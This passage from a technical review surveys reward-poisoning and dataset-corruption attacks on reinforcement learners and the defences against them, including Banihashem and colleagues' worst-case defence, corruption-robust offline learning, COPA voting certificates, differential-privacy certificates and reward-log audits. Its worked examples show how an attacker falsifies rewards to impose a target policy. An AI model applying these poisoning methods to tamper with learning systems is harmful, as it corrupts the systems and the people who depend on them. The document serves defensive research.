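Both conditions apply only in states that the target policy visits. The false rewards r̂ must be a linear function of the learner's features, with coefficients of limited size. If ε* is positive, an attacker who knows the environment can impose the target policy with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than training time. Otherwise, the environment is "intrinsically robust" to that target, and a successful attack requires tampering proportional to training time, even against a standard learner with no defences.

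Suppose a learner chooses between a small advertisement of size 0.5, which earns 0.4, and a large one of size 1, which earns 0.8. The learner assumes that reward is proportional to size, and the attacker wants it to choose the small one. If the learner receives the true reward of 0.4 for the small one, it must estimate 0.8 per unit of size, so the large one looks better by 0.4 and ε* is −0.4. The attacker could report 0 for the large one, but the learner's estimate would return to 0.8 as genuine records of the small one accumulated. To succeed, the attacker would have to keep falsifying the small one's reward as well.

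### Working back from the poisoned rewards

A defender who receives poisoned rewards can try to work out what the originals might have been. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic assume that the attacker knows the environment and makes the smallest change, measured by the norm of order 2, that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a margin ε. The defender knows the dynamics and sees the poisoned rewards R̂. It can identify the target policy, because this is the best policy under those rewards. It then solves

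$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R}\ \rho^{\pi}(R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat R=\mathcal A(R,\pi^\dagger,\varepsilon)$$

where ρ is a policy's score and 𝒜 is the attacker's calculation. In words, the defender considers every original reward function that the attack would have turned into R̂, and picks the policy with the best worst-case score.

This works because the cheapest attack leaves a trace. An attacker who minimises cost pushes a rival policy down only until it trails the target by exactly ε. Rivals that trail by exactly that amount are therefore suspicious. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the possible original rewards are

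$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\left(\psi^{(s,a)}-\psi^{\dagger}\right),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0$$

Θ is the set of suspicious departures from the target. ψ† contains the share of discounted time the target policy spends on each action in each state, and ψ^(s,a) contains the same shares for the policy that takes action a in state s but otherwise follows the target. The α values are unknown and can be arbitrarily large.

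Suppose there is one state, action A earns 1, action B earns 0, and the attacker wants B to appear better by 0.1. The smallest attack changes both rewards by 0.55, so A appears to earn 0.45 and B 0.55. The defender infers that the true rewards are 0.45 + α for A and 0.55 − α for B, where α is an unknown amount. If it chose B more often than A, a large α would make its true score arbitrarily bad. The best safe policy chooses each action half the time and scores 0.5 under both the poisoned and the true rewards. The true score is 0 for a learner without a defence and 1 for a learner with clean data.

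The defence policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards, so the defender can calculate a guaranteed minimum, but the defence may still do no better than the target policy. Banihashem and colleagues give a condition that the defender can check, and prove that when the condition doesn't hold, the defence is worse than doing nothing for some possible original rewards. When actions do not affect the next state, as in this example, the defence roughly halves the loss.

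In a four-state test, the best policy scored 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defence 0.03. (The paper's caption says the −0.42 was measured under the poisoned rewards, but its other statements fit only if it was measured under the true rewards.) The defence also scored higher than the target in a nine-state environment and an 18-state maze, if the defender's upper limit on ε was high enough.

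If that limit is too low, the defender finds nothing suspicious and adopts the attacker's policy. If it is too high and the data are clean, the defender may give up a good policy for no reason. In the one-state example, if 0.45 and 0.55 were the true rewards, choosing at random would lower the average reward by 0.05 points. An attacker who knows the defender's limit can use a larger margin, but this requires larger changes to the rewards.

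The defence also depends on the attacker being precise. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned rewards, the defence still beat the target policy but did worse than it had without noise, because it missed some of the suspicious departures. Loosening the test for equal margins helped when the rewards were noisy but could do harm when they were not. The U2 attacker, who is unsure of the environment, makes larger reductions than necessary and leaves uneven margins. The defence may therefore work less well against U2 than against an attacker who knows the environment fully, although Banihashem and colleagues did not test this.

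### Corrupted datasets and missing data

Other defences make no assumption about the attacker's aim, only about how much it can change. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker inspects a clean dataset and replaces a fraction ε of the records with anything it likes. No learner can avoid a worst-case loss proportional to

$$d\,H\,\varepsilon$$

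where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features. For a tabular learner, d is the number of state-action pairs.

With 25 states and 4 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and the rarest accounts for at most 1% of the data. An attacker who can change 0.1% of all records can direct every change at that pair, corrupting at least a tenth of its records and shifting its average reward by 0.1 or more. The learner can't distinguish a pair that is really that good from one the attacker made look good. Under either assumption, it can lose at least 0.5 points in a ten-step episode. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker corrupts the same share of it.

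Zhang and colleagues' learner works backwards from the last step of the episode and estimates Q-values by robust regression, which limits the influence of outliers. If the data cover every direction in feature space, the extra loss is proportional to ε, and the learner doesn't need to know ε. But the guarantee becomes useless once ε exceeds the share of data in the least-covered direction, because the attacker can then replace all the evidence about that direction.

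When coverage is incomplete, the learner also subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions. It can then compete with any policy that the data cover, but its extra loss grows with √(κε). For a tabular learner, κ (kappa) is the coverage ratio that Zhou and colleagues' attack is designed to increase. It is high when the data rarely contain something the policy often does. Because of the square root, cutting the corrupted share ε to a quarter only halves this extra loss.

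The learner must also know ε, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable without full coverage. Suppose 1% of a dataset's records are of option 1, which always earned 1 point, and the rest are of option 2, which earned half a point on average. If the data are clean, option 1 is better. But if an attacker can change 1% of the records, option 1 might actually earn nothing, with all its recorded rewards faked. A learner that doesn't know ε must choose option 1 to do well on clean data, so it loses half a point if the data were poisoned this way. An online learner could find out which is true by trying option 1 more often.

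Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend this approach beyond linear models. They measure total corruption, ζ, instead of the fraction of corrupted records, and give less weight to records about which the learner is more uncertain. With d linear features and n episodes, the extra loss is proportional to ζd/n, so more data reduces it if total corruption stays fixed. The learner again needs to know ζ, and the data must cover the best policy. For preference data, Mandal and colleagues also obtain better guarantees with full coverage than with partial coverage, but their tests are preliminary simulations in a large grid world.

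### Training on separate parts of the data

A certificate is a numerical guarantee, such as the number of trajectories an attacker can change without affecting a decision. To obtain certificates, *COPA* divides a dataset of trajectories into separate groups using a hash function, which turns each trajectory's contents into a number that determines its group. An ordinary offline algorithm trains one policy per group, and the policies vote on each action. Adding or removing a trajectory can change only one group and therefore only one vote.

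Suppose 40 of 50 policies vote to brake and 10 vote to accelerate. If an attacker changes 14 votes, braking still wins by 26 to 24, so the decision is safe from the addition or removal of 14 trajectories. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups, so the certificate covers seven replacements. This holds whatever method the attacker uses and whatever the poisoned trajectories contain.

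Two variants also count votes from recent steps. This increased the certified sizes in Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, where the right action rarely changes. It was less useful in Breakout, a game about hitting a ball with a paddle, and in Highway, a driving simulator.

With 50 groups, simple voting and a deep Q-network, the average certificate covered 16.8 changes in Freeway, 2.1 in Breakout and 7.2 in Highway. The average score fell from 12.0 to 11.0 in Freeway and from 97.6 to 60.3 in Breakout, where scores varied widely. It barely changed in Highway. The largest certificate for a single decision in Freeway covered about 0.02% of the dataset's 121,892 trajectories.

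COPA can also certify a minimum total reward by searching every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. This requires a deterministic environment, and the number of sequences grows so quickly that the tests covered only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout.

### Adding noise to training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy instead of separate groups. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that a few records can have only a limited effect on the result. It was designed to protect people's data, but it also limits what a poisoner can do. If J is the expected total reward, then for one version of the method

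$$J(\text{poisoned})\ \ge\ e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J(\text{clean})-b\,\delta\big)$$

Here b is the largest possible total reward, δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε now measures how much the attacker's changes can affect the outcome. The more changes the attacker makes, the larger ε is. If ε is 0.69, the poisoned policy is guaranteed about half of the clean reward.

Unlike COPA's reward certificates, the method works with continuous actions and random environments. Liu and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies for each game and also let them vote on actions. The table shows their results for a deep Q-network, including their own run of COPA. The last column gives the average number of trajectories an attacker could change without affecting a decision.

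| Game | Defence | Score without an attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | None |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | None |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | High noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At a similar score, adding noise gave much larger certificates than COPA in Freeway but only slightly larger ones in Breakout. High noise lowered the score by about 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. With another algorithm, C51, it lowered the Breakout score by 74%. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the three noise levels lowered the score by 6%, 10% and 14%.

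Liu and colleagues also report that their method guarantees at least half the reward in Freeway when an attacker poisons 7.17% of the trajectories, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages appear to come from datasets of very different sizes. In Liu and colleagues' dataset of 976 trajectories, 7.17% is about 70, while 0.008% of the 121,892 in COPA's original dataset is about 10. The improvement is therefore probably closer to sevenfold than to 900-fold, the ratio of the two percentages.

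These certificates are small compared with published attacks. When the attacker can alter individual records, the average certificate for a Freeway decision with high noise covers 160 of 2 million records, or 0.008%. Zhou and colleagues altered 1% of a dataset, and Qiu and colleagues altered between 1% and 10%.

### Defending against an attacker who is still learning

The certificates apply to fixed datasets. Online, one false reward can change the learner's behaviour and therefore all its later data, so limiting the number of changed trajectories no longer limits the damage. BARBAR-RL's regret guarantee applies online, but only to small attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that, without extra help in exploring, the best guarantees for a run of T steps tolerate corruption of at most about one step in √T, or 0.1% of a million steps. U2 replaces every reward during its exploration phase, so the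 learner never receives the true rewards from that phase and no learning algorithm can recover them.

Operators could instead protect the connection between the environment and the learner. If the learner computes the reward from its own sensors, or the source signs each reward cryptographically, an outsider can't falsify it without breaking into the system. Encrypting rewards would also stop U2 and LCB-H from estimating which actions are good. But encryption alone wouldn't stop an attacker who can overwrite the rewards, since Rangi and colleagues' combined attack doesn't need to read them. The attack papers don't test any of these measures.

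The operator could also compare the learner's rewards with a separate log that the attacker cannot alter. This wouldn't require checking every step. If the operator checks a random 1% of steps, the chance of missing all of 300 false rewards is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Over a long run, the operator would eventually catch an attacker who changes only a few rewards per thousand steps. Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues studied a related idea for bandits in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2022). Checking rewards would not reveal action poisoning, where every reward is genuine, so the operator would also have to compare the actions the learner chose with those the machine carried out.

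*dataRLsec* (Pandian and Kshetri, 2026) proposes a defence for fixed datasets. The defender stores a hash of a small set of trusted trajectories and recalculates it before training to check whether the set has changed. A classifier then compares the main dataset with the trusted set, and the learner imitates the main dataset's trajectories, giving more weight to those that look trustworthy. The hash can reveal changes only to the trusted set, and only if they were made after the hash was stored. If no stored hash exists, the procedure creates one from the data it finds, which may already be poisoned. The paper shows a simulated robot performing worse after poisoning, but reports no results for the defence.

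Operators might also notice an attacker's exploration. U2's coin flips bring every action's average reward close to 0.5, usually within 0.03 after 1,000 tries, so operators could see the signs while the first learner is still training. Restarting the learner would not be enough, because the attacker would keep the data it had collected. LCB-H's experiments are harder to recognise. They make the same action lead to different outcomes in different episodes, but this may also happen in a real environment that changes over time.

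Some attacks have no exploration phase to detect. Rangi and colleagues' combined attack and Xu and Singh's fixed penalties both work from the first step. But their false rewards depend on whether the learner took the target action, so a defender could still expose them by comparing the rewards with an independent log.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The experiments described so far used simulators or public datasets, and none attacked a deployed reinforcement learner. Zhang and colleagues mention two real problems as motivation: Twitter users who led a chatbot to make racist and misogynistic remarks, and fake reviews that distorted recommendations. Both involved corrupted feedback, but they cite them as examples of data corruption in machine learning generally, not as cases in which someone calculated false rewards to impose a policy on a reinforcement learner.

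*COPA* and Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 industry survey in which companies ranked data poisoning as the attack on machine learning that concerned them most. The survey doesn't show how often attackers have poisoned a reinforcement learner or whether those attacks succeeded.
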